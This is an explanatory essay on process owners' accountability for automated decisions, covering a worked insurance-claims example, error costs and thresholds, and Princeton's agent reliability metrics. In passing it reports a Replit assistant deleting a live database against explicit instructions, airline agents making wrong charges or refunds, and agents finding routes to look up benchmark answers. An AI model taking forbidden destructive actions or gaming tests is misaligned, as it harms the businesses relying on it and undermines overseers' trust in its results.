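# Predictability and accountability in automated decisions: the role of the process owner

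## What does a process owner answer for?

Many organisations let software make decisions that clerks and junior managers used to make. A bank's model approves or declines a loan, an insurer's system pays a claim, a recruitment tool ranks applicants, and an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over several steps by itself) issues a refund or changes software while customers are using it. These are usually called automated decisions, a term that also covers systems that only prepare a choice for a person to make. The process owner is the manager who answers for the results of such a process. Boards, regulators and angry customers bring their questions to this manager, even though he or she usually did not build the system and often could not read its code or mathematics.

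The role of process owner is older than the technology of automated decisions, and by 2018 *Process owners in business process management* (Danilova, 2018) could review 100 academic papers and ten books relevant to it. Companies appointed process owners because work such as claims handling runs across several departments, each responsible for only its own part. Garbutt, Seymour and Rudman (2017), in *Towards a Business Process Owner Competency Framework*, describe someone who has overall responsibility for how the process performs from end to end and tracks it with metrics. They asked four executives, six senior managers and a consultant at three South African financial firms what skills the job needs. Of the 156 remarks they coded, 45 concerned methods for designing and improving processes, six concerned numerical and data skills, and three concerned metrics. They concluded that technical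 skills are for process analysts, not owners. That division of labour was sensible when an owner could ask a clerk why a claim had failed, but it is less sensible when a statistical model does the clerk's work.

### One claim, step by step

At a hypothetical insurer, the head of claims owns a process that receives 10,000 claims a month. An AI system pays or refuses 8,000 of them on its own and refers the other 2,000 to staff.

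Real insurers make similar choices about how much of a process to automate, and one company can choose differently for two processes. Allianz fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 and sent uncertain cases to human experts, according to its March 2026 statement *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. For food spoilage claims, AI agents only make recommendations and a claims professional makes every payout decision, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*.

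At the invented insurer, a single claim passes through these steps:

| Step | What happens to the claim | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The customer uploads an invoice and photographs; the system adds the policy and past claims | The customer, and whoever designed the form |
| Score | A model turns the data into a number, say 0.93, as an estimate of the chance that the claim is valid | The model builder, who may work for an outside provider |
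| Decision rule | Pay above one score, refuse below another, refer the rest | The process owner, unless the builder's default settings stay in place |
| Action | Money leaves the account, or a refusal letter goes out | The process owner, through payment limits and letter templates |
| Contact | A call-centre worker explains the result to the customer | The front-line user, who cannot change it |
| Review | Staff decide referred claims and look again at disputed ones | The reviewers, with the time and powers that the owner gives them |
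| Effect | The customer has the money or goes without | Nobody, unless the customer complains |

A claim with a score of 0.93 is paid only because someone wrote a rule to pay every claim that scores above, say, 0.90. The rule is easy to overlook because it may be one line on a settings page, but setting it is the step where a head of claims can contribute most.

Real chains can be harder to follow. In *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) traced a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. A chat program only asks the candidate questions and records the answers. The system converts each answer into a normalised form, a separate model gives it a sub-score, and the system ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of their sub-scores. A recruiter works from the ranked list, and a recruiting manager is formally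 responsible for filling the post. Sometimes outside human assessors do the scoring instead, and the recruiter's screen does not show which scores came from a person.

The vendor describes the tool as support for recruiters, who still make the decisions. Recruiters can open every answer and disagree with its score, but they cannot change the score or the ranking. When there are many applications, accepting the ranking is much less work than challenging it, so in practice the decision tends to shift to the software, even though the manager remains formally responsible. Brännström and colleagues also found that the vendor's own risk assessment focused too much on the accuracy and fairness of the models and too little on how models and people reached a decision together.

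European law calls the vendor here the provider and the municipality the deployer, and gives each its own duties. Each knows things the other does not. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) lists facts about a customer's business that a provider cannot see. When an AI agent changes live software, the provider sees a command, while the deployer knows which services depend on the change, how to undo it and who should have approved it. Buying a model does not transfer the deployer's responsibility to the vendor. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising an opinion of the EU's insurance supervisor, notes that insurers remain responsible for the systems they use even when third parties developed them.

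The worker who speaks to the customer may have less control than anyone else in the organisation. In the workplaces that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) covers, automated underwriting systems decided whether to take on a customer's risk, and workers passed on the approvals and denials and had to explain them.

Organisations often record such divisions in a RACI matrix, a table of who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. *HADA* (2025), a proposed architecture for automated decisions, includes an illustrative matrix for a lender. In the row for an individual loan decision, the software does the work, a business manager is accountable as the process owner would be, and the data scientists have no entry.

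### What ownership requires

It is fair to hold a manager accountable on those terms only if the manager has the means to meet them. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022) offers a usable definition of the role in its Hourglass Model, a framework that researchers at the University of Turku developed with industry partners and tested with a large Finnish financial company. Under the model, every AI system has an "AI system owner", who oversees the decisions to develop, deploy, operate and retire it. The owner should understand the system well enough to make "informed risk-reward decisions", and should have the authority and resources to keep it in line with the organisation's values and its tolerance for risk. Australian government agencies have a comparable role, the accountable use case owner.

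This definition requires only limited knowledge of the system. A head of claims needs to know which claims it handles badly, how often, and with what consequences, because those are the risks the owner accepts by using it. They don't need to know how the model weighs a blurred invoice. The tasks that Mäntymäki and colleagues assign to the owner fit this reading. The owner makes sure the organisation documents the intended use, guards against misuse, and sets the performance the system must reach before launch and maintain afterwards. The owner also reads the documentation before approving a new version, arranges alarms and periodic "health checks", and acts when monitoring detects a breach.

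The framework has a separate "algorithm owner" for the component that does the calculating, a role much closer to the model builder's. The builder answers for whether the model meets its specification and whether its data are fit for use. The head of claims answers for whether a model that meets its specification should be refusing water damage claims.

The roles of process owner and system owner do not always match. A process may use several AI systems or share one with another department, and an organisation may well name someone in IT as system owner. The head of claims would then answer for results that depend on another manager's authority. It is still fair to test whether the person who answers for the results has the knowledge, authority and resources to do so. A recruiting manager whose recruiters cannot correct a score lacks the necessary authority, even if it is written into the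 job description.

### A good model and a good decision

The insurer's system settles 8,000 claims a month on its own and gets 240 of them wrong, so its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, is 97%. Accuracy counts every error equally, but some of these errors cost more than others. In 160 cases the system pays a claim it should have refused, which costs 400 euros each time. In the other 80 it refuses a claim it should have paid, which costs 1,500 euros. The wrong payments cost 64,000 euros a month and the wrong refusals 120,000, so a third of the errors account for about two thirds of the cost. If the two counts were swapped, accuracy would still be 97%, but the monthly cost would rise from 184,000 euros to 272,000.

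Statisticians call the two kinds of error false positives (a yes that should have been a no) and false negatives (a no that should have been a yes). Which label applies to which error depends on what the model is designed to detect. If it is designed to identify valid claims, wrongly paid claims are the false positives. If it is designed to detect fraud, the labels are reversed, and a sales promise of few false positives means that few customers will be wrongly refused. An owner is safer asking how many claims are wrongly paid and how many are wrongly refused.

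It also helps to ask what total a percentage is based on. Eighty wrong refusals are 1% of the 8,000 claims, but if the system refused only 800 claims, they are 10% of the refusals, which is the figure a refused customer would care about.

The mix of errors depends on the threshold, the score at which the rule switches from one action to another. With a lower threshold for payment, the rule approves more valid claims but also more invalid ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. This trade-off would disappear only if the model separated valid from invalid claims perfectly.

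The two costs indicate roughly where to set the threshold between refusing and paying. Suppose that the score *p* is the chance that a claim is valid, and that the insurer can only pay or refuse. Paying is a mistake when the claim is invalid, so its average cost is 400 × (1 − *p*) euros. Refusing is a mistake when the claim is valid, so its average cost is 1,500 × *p* euros. These costs are equal when *p* is 400/1,900, or about 0.21. On these figures, paying has the lower average cost whenever the chance that the claim is valid exceeds 21%, even if the claim is probably invalid. An automatic answer costs most on average for claims near the threshold, so those are the natural ones to refer to staff.

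Most claims departments would find that result odd, and it depends on a judgment about whose losses count as well as on arithmetic. The insurer loses the 400 euros, but a customer loses the 1,500. An insurer that counted only its own money, and expected few complaints, would refuse far more claims. Someone with authority over the process, not the model builder, has to decide which losses should count and be ready to defend the choice.

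US bank regulators make a similar distinction between a model and its use. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies, states that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk "if it is misapplied or misused". For example, a fraud model might work as its builder promised, with one in five of the claims it flags being fraudulent. That accuracy makes the flag a useful reason to look more closely at a claim, but refusing every flagged claim would turn away four honest customers for each fraudulent one.

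A weak model, on the other hand, can be harmless. If a model is bad at guessing which claims are urgent but only sorts a queue that staff clear by the evening, its mistakes do little harm. The Federal Reserve accepts that banks may class some models as immaterial, based on their purpose and how much business depends on their output. Banks may then do little more than list these models and watch for conditions that would make them material. This guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank could not simply apply it to a claims agent, but the distinction between a model and its use holds for any type of model.

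### Answering to someone

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than ordinary use, in which "accountability" can mean almost any kind of good conduct.

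Under this definition, an insurer that publishes its error rates is transparent, but it is not yet accountable if no particular person or body can question it about them. A manager who can switch the system off has control, but is not accountable if they never have to justify how they use it. The software cannot be the accountable actor either, because AI systems lack legal personhood, as *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) points out.

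The head of claims did not personally decide any of the 240 bad claims, but does need to justify letting the system settle claims of that sort, setting or accepting the thresholds, giving the reviewers the time they had, and acting or failing to act when the figures changed. How much of the blame falls on the head of claims depends on the forum. Bovens describes hierarchical accountability, in which the person at the top answers to outsiders for everything below, and individual accountability, in which the forum judges people by what they themselves contributed. On the hierarchical view, the head of claims answers for all 240 errors. On the individual view, an error that began in the vendor's training data counts mainly against the vendor's staff. Most public organisations officially follow the hierarchical scheme, though Bovens thinks the individual one is morally far more adequate when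 a forum imposes penalties.

The process owner also has to answer different questions from different forums, and reporting 97% accuracy will not satisfy any of them. The finance director will ask about the 64,000 euros paid out in error, and an ombudsman will ask about the 80 customers who got nothing. An internal auditor will ask who approved the threshold and on what evidence.

The head of claims has to be able to judge the system, watch it and answer for it. Judging it means knowing before launch what kinds of claim it will get wrong, and whether the insurer and its customers can accept those errors. Watching it matters because errors can rise from 240 to 400 a month while every payment still goes out on time. When a customer asks why 1,500 euros never arrived, the head of claims needs reasons that someone outside the department could check.

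## What makes an automated decision predictable, and how is that measured?

A head of claims who knows that a system gets 97% of claims right still does not know which ones it is likely to get wrong. Knowing this can be more useful than another point or two of accuracy. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting the successes and failures of AI systems as its own research field, goes further, arguing that a system that often fails can still be useful if people can anticipate its validity envelope, the conditions under which they can expect it to work acceptably.

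The paper describes six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but do well on different journeys. One system's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can tell in advance which trips to take. Predicting the results of the next two requires knowing both. The last two show no simple pattern with either factor, so a passenger cannot reliably tell which trips to take.

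### Two systems that are both 90% accurate

Suppose two vendors each offer the insurer a system that settles 8,000 claims a month and gets 90% of them right. System A is right nine times out of ten on every type of claim, and its errors are random within each type. System B handles ten equally common types of claim. It is always right on nine of them and always wrong on the tenth, burst pipes.

Each system makes 800 mistakes a month. With System B, the head of claims can send the 800 burst-pipe claims to staff and leave the other 7,200 to the software, which will get them all right. System A's mistakes can't be singled out in advance like this, so staff would have to look at all 8,000 claims to catch them.

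If the head of claims picks a claim at random and submits it five times, System A has a 0.59 chance (0.9⁵) of getting it right every time. System B has a 0.90 chance, because it always gives the same answer to the same claim.

System B is better only for an owner who knows about the burst pipes. Until somebody finds the pattern, every customer with a burst pipe gets the wrong answer, and gets it again if the insurer reruns the claim on appeal. Under System A, a rerun would correct most mistakes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also recommends weighing predictability against performance, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable.

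The paper formally defines the envelope as the largest group of cases in which the system's average performance reaches a chosen level and forecasts of its results stay within a chosen margin of error. For System B, that group is all claims except those for burst pipes. If the insurer requires 95% accuracy, System A has no envelope. Tightening either limit leaves more claims for staff, so choosing the limits is a business decision, like choosing the score above which the system pays.

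Real systems fall somewhere between A and B, and a person, the system itself, or a separate model trained on the system's past results must forecast their failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that Zhou and colleagues (2022) used a separate model to forecast when GPT-3, a language model of that time, would fail at reformatting data. Rejecting every task with a forecast chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers among those that remained rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, which is a large gain from a crude rule, though nearly a third were still wrong.

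Forecasts based on a few simple facts about a case can be nearly as accurate as those that use every available fact. In another experiment that the paper describes, Burnell and colleagues (2022) forecast which navigation tasks AI agents would complete in a competition. They measured forecasting error on a scale where 0 is perfect. Forecasts based only on the average success rate of all the agents had an error of 0.248, and using each agent's own average reduced it to 0.176. Adding three facts about the task (the size of the reward, its distance and one coordinate of its position) reduced the error to 0.154. Using every available fact reduced it only slightly further, to 0.148. A claims department could try the same with the type of claim, the amount and the quality of the photographs.

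### Four dimensions of reliability

The fullest attempt to measure such properties in AI agents comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge whether a system is dependable. They found four concerns that recur under different names:

- **Consistency:** whether the system behaves the same way when someone runs the same case again.
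- **Robustness:** whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its results.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm follows.

They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Their "predictability" covers only the confidence that the system itself reports, not what staff or a separate forecasting model could anticipate. System B would score badly if it reported full confidence on burst pipes, even if the head of claims could easily foresee the failure.

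### Consistency

Outcome consistency is calculated from *p*, the share of repeated runs of one case that give the right outcome. Each case scores (2*p* − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all cases. A case scores 1 if its runs are all right or all wrong, and 0 if half are right. System A has a *p* of 0.9 on every claim, so it scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. System B has a *p* of either 1 or 0 on each claim, so it scores 1.

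A high consistency score therefore doesn't mean that an agent performs well. Rabanser and colleagues publish their results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that includes scores for a set of airline customer-service tasks. The top-ranked agent on its *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page is right 83.1% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.77. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, is almost as consistent on the same tasks, at 0.76, but its accuracy is 20.5%, according to the tracker's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, so much of its consistency comes from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

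The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs, one odd result lowers a case's score from 1 to 0.36, and two lower it to 0.04. Small samples also inflate scores on average. Five runs per claim would give System A an expected score of 0.71 instead of 0.64, and a system that decided by tossing a coin would score about 0.20 instead of 0. An owner comparing two vendors should check that both used the same number of runs.

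Figures from the study's first version, a preprint, are not comparable with the final ones. The original formula overstated the variation between runs, so any task without a unanimous result scored zero, even one with four successes out of five. Several readers spotted the error, and the final paper and the tracker use the corrected formula. The preprint put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, while the tracker's averages across both sets of tasks now range from 0.55 to 0.87. Another reason to ignore the older figures is that the team has since closed several routes by which agents could look up the answers to some of the test questions.

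Other consistency metrics compare how the agent worked on each run. One measures whether it takes the same kinds of action, another whether it takes them in the same order, and a third how much cost and time vary. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order. In a refund process, an agent might check the customer's identity before opening the account on Monday and after opening it on Tuesday. An auditor would want to know about that change in order, even if the refund was correct both times.

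### Why the same input can give a different answer

A conventional scoring model normally returns the same number whenever it receives the same data, but a language model often gives different outputs for the same input. Part of this variation is deliberate. Language models produce text one fragment at a time, and the software chooses each fragment partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable fragment, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. In practice they often don't, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

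Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1. In one demonstration, eight numbers whose true total is zero produced 102 different totals when added in different orders.

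A provider's servers process requests from many customers together in batches. The size of a batch can change how the chips split up a calculation, and therefore the order in which they add numbers. As a result, the answer an insurer gets about a claim can depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. The differences are usually tiny, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

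Thinking Machines rejects an explanation common among engineers, that results vary because parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a server that received exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same results. Whoever runs the servers can fix the problem by writing the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size, though they then run somewhat more slowly. A process owner can't achieve the same thing by setting the temperature to zero, but can ask whether the provider offers this fix.

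### Robustness

Each robustness metric divides the system's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, and caps the result at 1. An agent that gets 90% of claims right from tidy test descriptions but 72% from customers' own words scores 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues apply this calculation to reworded instructions, technical faults, and altered formats, such as a new date format in a database.

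Robustness is a ratio, so an inaccurate system can still score well on it. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 on the airline tasks, where it had little accuracy to lose. Like consistency, robustness is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

### How good is the system's confidence?

Many systems can attach a confidence figure to each decision, which a process owner may want to use to send doubtful cases to staff. Three metrics measure how reliable those figures are. Five claims are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real test would need hundreds.

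| Claim | Stated confidence | Was the decision right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | No |
| 4 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.60 | No |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. To measure it, a tester sorts the claims into groups with similar confidence. The top three claims have an average confidence of 0.90, but two of the three decisions were right, a gap of 0.23. The bottom two have an average confidence of 0.65, and one of the two decisions was right, a gap of 0.15. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.20. This is the calibration error, and the calibration score is 1 minus the error, here 0.80.

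Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right decisions from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong decision in which the right one had the higher confidence. The table contains six such pairs, and five are in the correct order. In the sixth, claim 4 was right at 0.70 and claim 3 was wrong at 0.85. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

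The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between each claim's stated confidence and its result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The five squares add up to 1.185, so the average is 0.24. Claim 3 accounts for about three fifths of the sum, because squaring gives confident mistakes much more weight. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the average from 1 so that higher scores are better, which gives 0.76.

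A system can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. If System A reported 90% confidence on every claim, its calibration would be perfect, but the figure would not help anyone decide which claims to check. Its AUROC would be 0.5, with ties counted as half, while its Brier-based score would still be 0.91. Someone who knew about System B's burst pipes could forecast its results perfectly and score 1.00. That is only 0.09 higher than a forecast that uses no information about individual claims. The AUROC is therefore the more useful measure for an owner who wants to pick out the doubtful cases.

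### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier-based score standing for predictability. Safety gets a separate score:

1 − (share of tasks with a rule violation) × (average severity of the violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does something disastrous in the other 1% gets a safety score of 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1). Averaging that score with three other good ones would hide the disasters. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of the average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

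The separate score has a similar weakness. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, since 0.04 × 0.25 is 0.01. An insurer might tolerate an agent that skips a minor step in one conversation out of 25, but not one that reveals a stranger's medical records in one out of 100. Owners should ask for frequency and severity separately, and read the serious cases themselves. In one serious incident that helped prompt the study, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

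### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to simulated customers and changes bookings or pays refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. An earlier team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the 26 that passed its checks.

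Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers repeated the tests with instructions reworded to resemble those of real users, including typing errors and abbreviations, and with faults and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Self-rating is a basic method, but customers who use a commercial model through its standard interface often have nothing better.

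Accuracy has grown much faster than reliability. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the newest models, were no more reliable than their predecessors. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87.

Those ranges exaggerate the contrast, because a score that starts at 0.69 has little room to rise. A fairer comparison is how far each score falls short of perfection. Between the least and the most accurate agent, the shortfall in accuracy shrinks by about three quarters, from 83 points to 20, and the shortfall in reliability shrinks by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. By this measure, reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the gain is more than marginal.

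The averages also hide movements in opposite directions. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google gives separate results for each benchmark:

| Model (release) | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
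| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

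Nearly everything except discrimination improved in the 13 months between the two Flash models. Discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57 on GAIA and stayed close to chance on the airline tasks. An owner who switched to the newer model would get fewer mistakes but, on tasks like GAIA's, would find it harder to tell which answers to check.

Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration and Brier scores could be higher than its predecessor's simply because it made fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at judging its own work. An agent that reported 100% confidence on every airline task and was right 80.8% of the time would score 0.81 on both measures. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.81 for calibration and 0.82 on the Brier measure. Its predecessor was right 59.0% of the time and scored 0.60 on both. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but these two depend on it when a model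 is overconfident.

Anthropic's recent models were better calibrated on GAIA, where their stated confidence came close to their actual success rates. On τ-bench, dropping low-confidence answers clearly raised accuracy only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. For most other models, it worked no better than dropping answers at random. Recent models' confidence generally separates correct from incorrect answers on τ-bench better than earlier models' did, but the improvement started from a very low level.

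Agents coped better with technical faults than with ordinary changes of wording. On the tracker, 12 of the 15 agents score 0.95 or more for robustness to faults, but only two do for rewording, where the lowest score is 0.76. However, the fault test was mild. It introduced a fault into 20% of calls to outside tools, but the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Under this published procedure, only about 2% of calls failed permanently (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the high scores are weak evidence that an agent would cope with a serious outage.

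Recent models broke fewer of the airline's rules, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged these violations, and the study lists that model's reliability among its limitations.

In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. The finding holds for models up to that point, but the tracker has no data on whether later ones have closed the gap.

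### Objections

Rabanser and colleagues argue that higher accuracy does not guarantee predictability, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Systems A and B do. They accept in their appendix that an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can report full confidence every time, but they note that current models are well short of that on realistic tasks.

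The accuracy needed depends on the process. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, say reliability stops being a concern for autonomous, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. For 8,000 claims a month, that range runs from eight errors a month to roughly one a year. A head of claims could probably accept eight unpredictable errors a month that cost at most 1,500 euros each, but the manager of an agent that changes live software probably could not, because one error there can stop the whole business. For cheap and reversible decisions, then, the other measurements may well become unnecessary at a lower accuracy than the essay implies.

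The essay also raises the possibility that reliability is improving quickly in absolute terms. If the trend at the time continued linearly, agents would be fully reliable within three years. The three writers doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. That is a reasonable guess, but their data do not show whether it is correct.

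Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A tool for generating ideas would be of little use if it produced the same list every time, and an agent that follows one fixed path may adapt badly to a new obstacle. The appendix addresses this by letting organisations weight the dimensions differently or leave some out. That works well enough for decisions about entitlements. Two customers with the same policy and the same loss should get the same answer, so outcome consistency matters a great deal. The order in which the agent read the invoice and the photographs usually matters less, unless a rule prescribes it.

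Two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, are also a narrow basis for conclusions about a whole industry, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this limitation in *Consistency as a Testable Property* by testing two other agents on software repair, data transformation and calls to software functions. Their results support the finding that agents choose similar tools from run to run but use them in a different order.

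The two studies found different weaknesses in robustness. The agents that Raj and colleagues tested stayed fairly consistent when the wording changed, with scores between 0.75 and 0.90, but did worse when the data or tools changed. One agent's accuracy fell to 0.1% when it had to use XML, a common data format, instead of its usual format. The Princeton team found that agents coped well with new formats but less well with changes in wording. The studies tested different models and different changes, so neither result is a safe guide to how a third system will behave. An owner has to test the changes likely to occur in their own process, such as a new claim form or a redesigned database.

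Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, because people cannot list every task the agents will meet or agree on what counts as a failure. Process owners can come much closer to measuring reliability in this sense than designers of public benchmarks can. A claims department, for example, knows its mix of claims and can define a wrong payment.

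### How reliable is reliable enough?

Rabanser and colleagues propose that a system should have to be more reliable the more autonomy an organisation gives it. An erratic suggestion is mostly a nuisance when a person approves each output before it takes effect, but every mistake reaches a customer when the system acts without approval. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft, but they don't say what the minimum should be.

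An owner can use costs to work towards a figure. At the insurer, the 240 mistakes cost 184,000 euros a month, or about 767 euros each. At that rate, the 800 mistakes made by either System A or System B would cost about 613,000 euros a month if nobody checked the claims. Suppose a staff check costs 20 euros and, optimistically, catches every mistake. Checking all of System A's claims would then cost 160,000 euros a month, while checking only System B's burst-pipe claims would cost 16,000.

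On these figures, System A is worth having as an assistant if someone reviews everything it does, but it should not settle any type of claim alone. System B can settle nine types alone from the first day, as long as the head of claims knows which type not to give it.

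## What should an owner check before a system goes live?

An owner should ideally find a weakness like System B's burst pipes before any customer is wrongly refused. By then the vendor has usually supplied an accuracy figure and a demonstration, and somebody has set a launch date. Researchers who watched managers in that position decide whether to trust a system found that the managers often relied on poor evidence.

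### What managers go by

*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes six months inside an American e-commerce company, where Passi worked as a data scientist while studying the team. One project predicted which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. The team described the better of its two models as about 30% accurate, meaning that 30 of every 100 customers it flagged went on to cancel. A business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90% considered this a failure, but it may not have been. If 3% of all customers cancel, the flagged customers cancel at ten times the rate of customers picked at random.

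The analysts nevertheless called the results useful within minutes of seeing them. Accuracy came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at any customer's account. A list of the model's most important factors persuaded the analysts because it matched what they already paid attention to. That match is weak evidence that the results are useful, since a model can use sensible factors and still pick the wrong customers.

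Another project predicted whether people looking for car loans had credit scores above 500, because dealers tended to turn down anyone below that. Many applicants scored between 476 and 525, and for them the data was not enough to tell which side of 500 they were on. The data scientist deleted all of these applicants from the data and reached 76% accuracy. That figure therefore covered only the easier cases, and dealers would still have to handle applicants in the deleted range.

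The business team disliked the number, could not follow the explanation of the neural network behind it, and refused even a pilot. The director of data science had wanted a pilot to make up for the missing explanation. I think the pilot was the better idea because, unlike an explanation of the network, a pilot that included the deleted band would have exposed the problem.

Experiments suggest that first impressions can make people more or less willing to rely on an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled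 163 studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. A head of claims may therefore judge a system by whether its demonstration happened to include a mistake, which is a good reason to write down the pass mark before the demonstration.

Expertise in the subject helps less than one might hope. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers at a large American hospital, most of them practising radiologists, for 11 months as they assessed five AI tools. The managers started from each tool's published AUROC, here a measure of how well its scores separated ill patients from healthy ones. The AUROC was 0.989 for a tool that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, and 0.93 for one that read mammograms, 0.11 higher than for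 radiologists. All five tools fell short of expectations in the hospital's own pilots.

To find the cause, the managers examined the labels, the answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. The labels were often the opinions of other radiologists, who regularly disagree. In the mammogram study, the radiologists worked without the patients' earlier images to keep the comparison with the software equal. The profession would regard this as malpractice in ordinary patient care.

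The hospital's pilots had a similar weakness, because for most cases they used the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists as the standard. When the managers projected one of these reference answers, an outline of a brain tumour, they doubted it too. The study is good evidence that a high published score did not predict agreement with local experts, but it does not show whether the systems or the experts were right.

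The managers made progress by asking what would happen if a tool made an error. They continued with a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, since doctors would still read every image. They also kept the brain tumour tool, despite its poor results in the pilot, because their existing way of measuring tumours was so bad. The future of the two breast cancer tools remained unclear.

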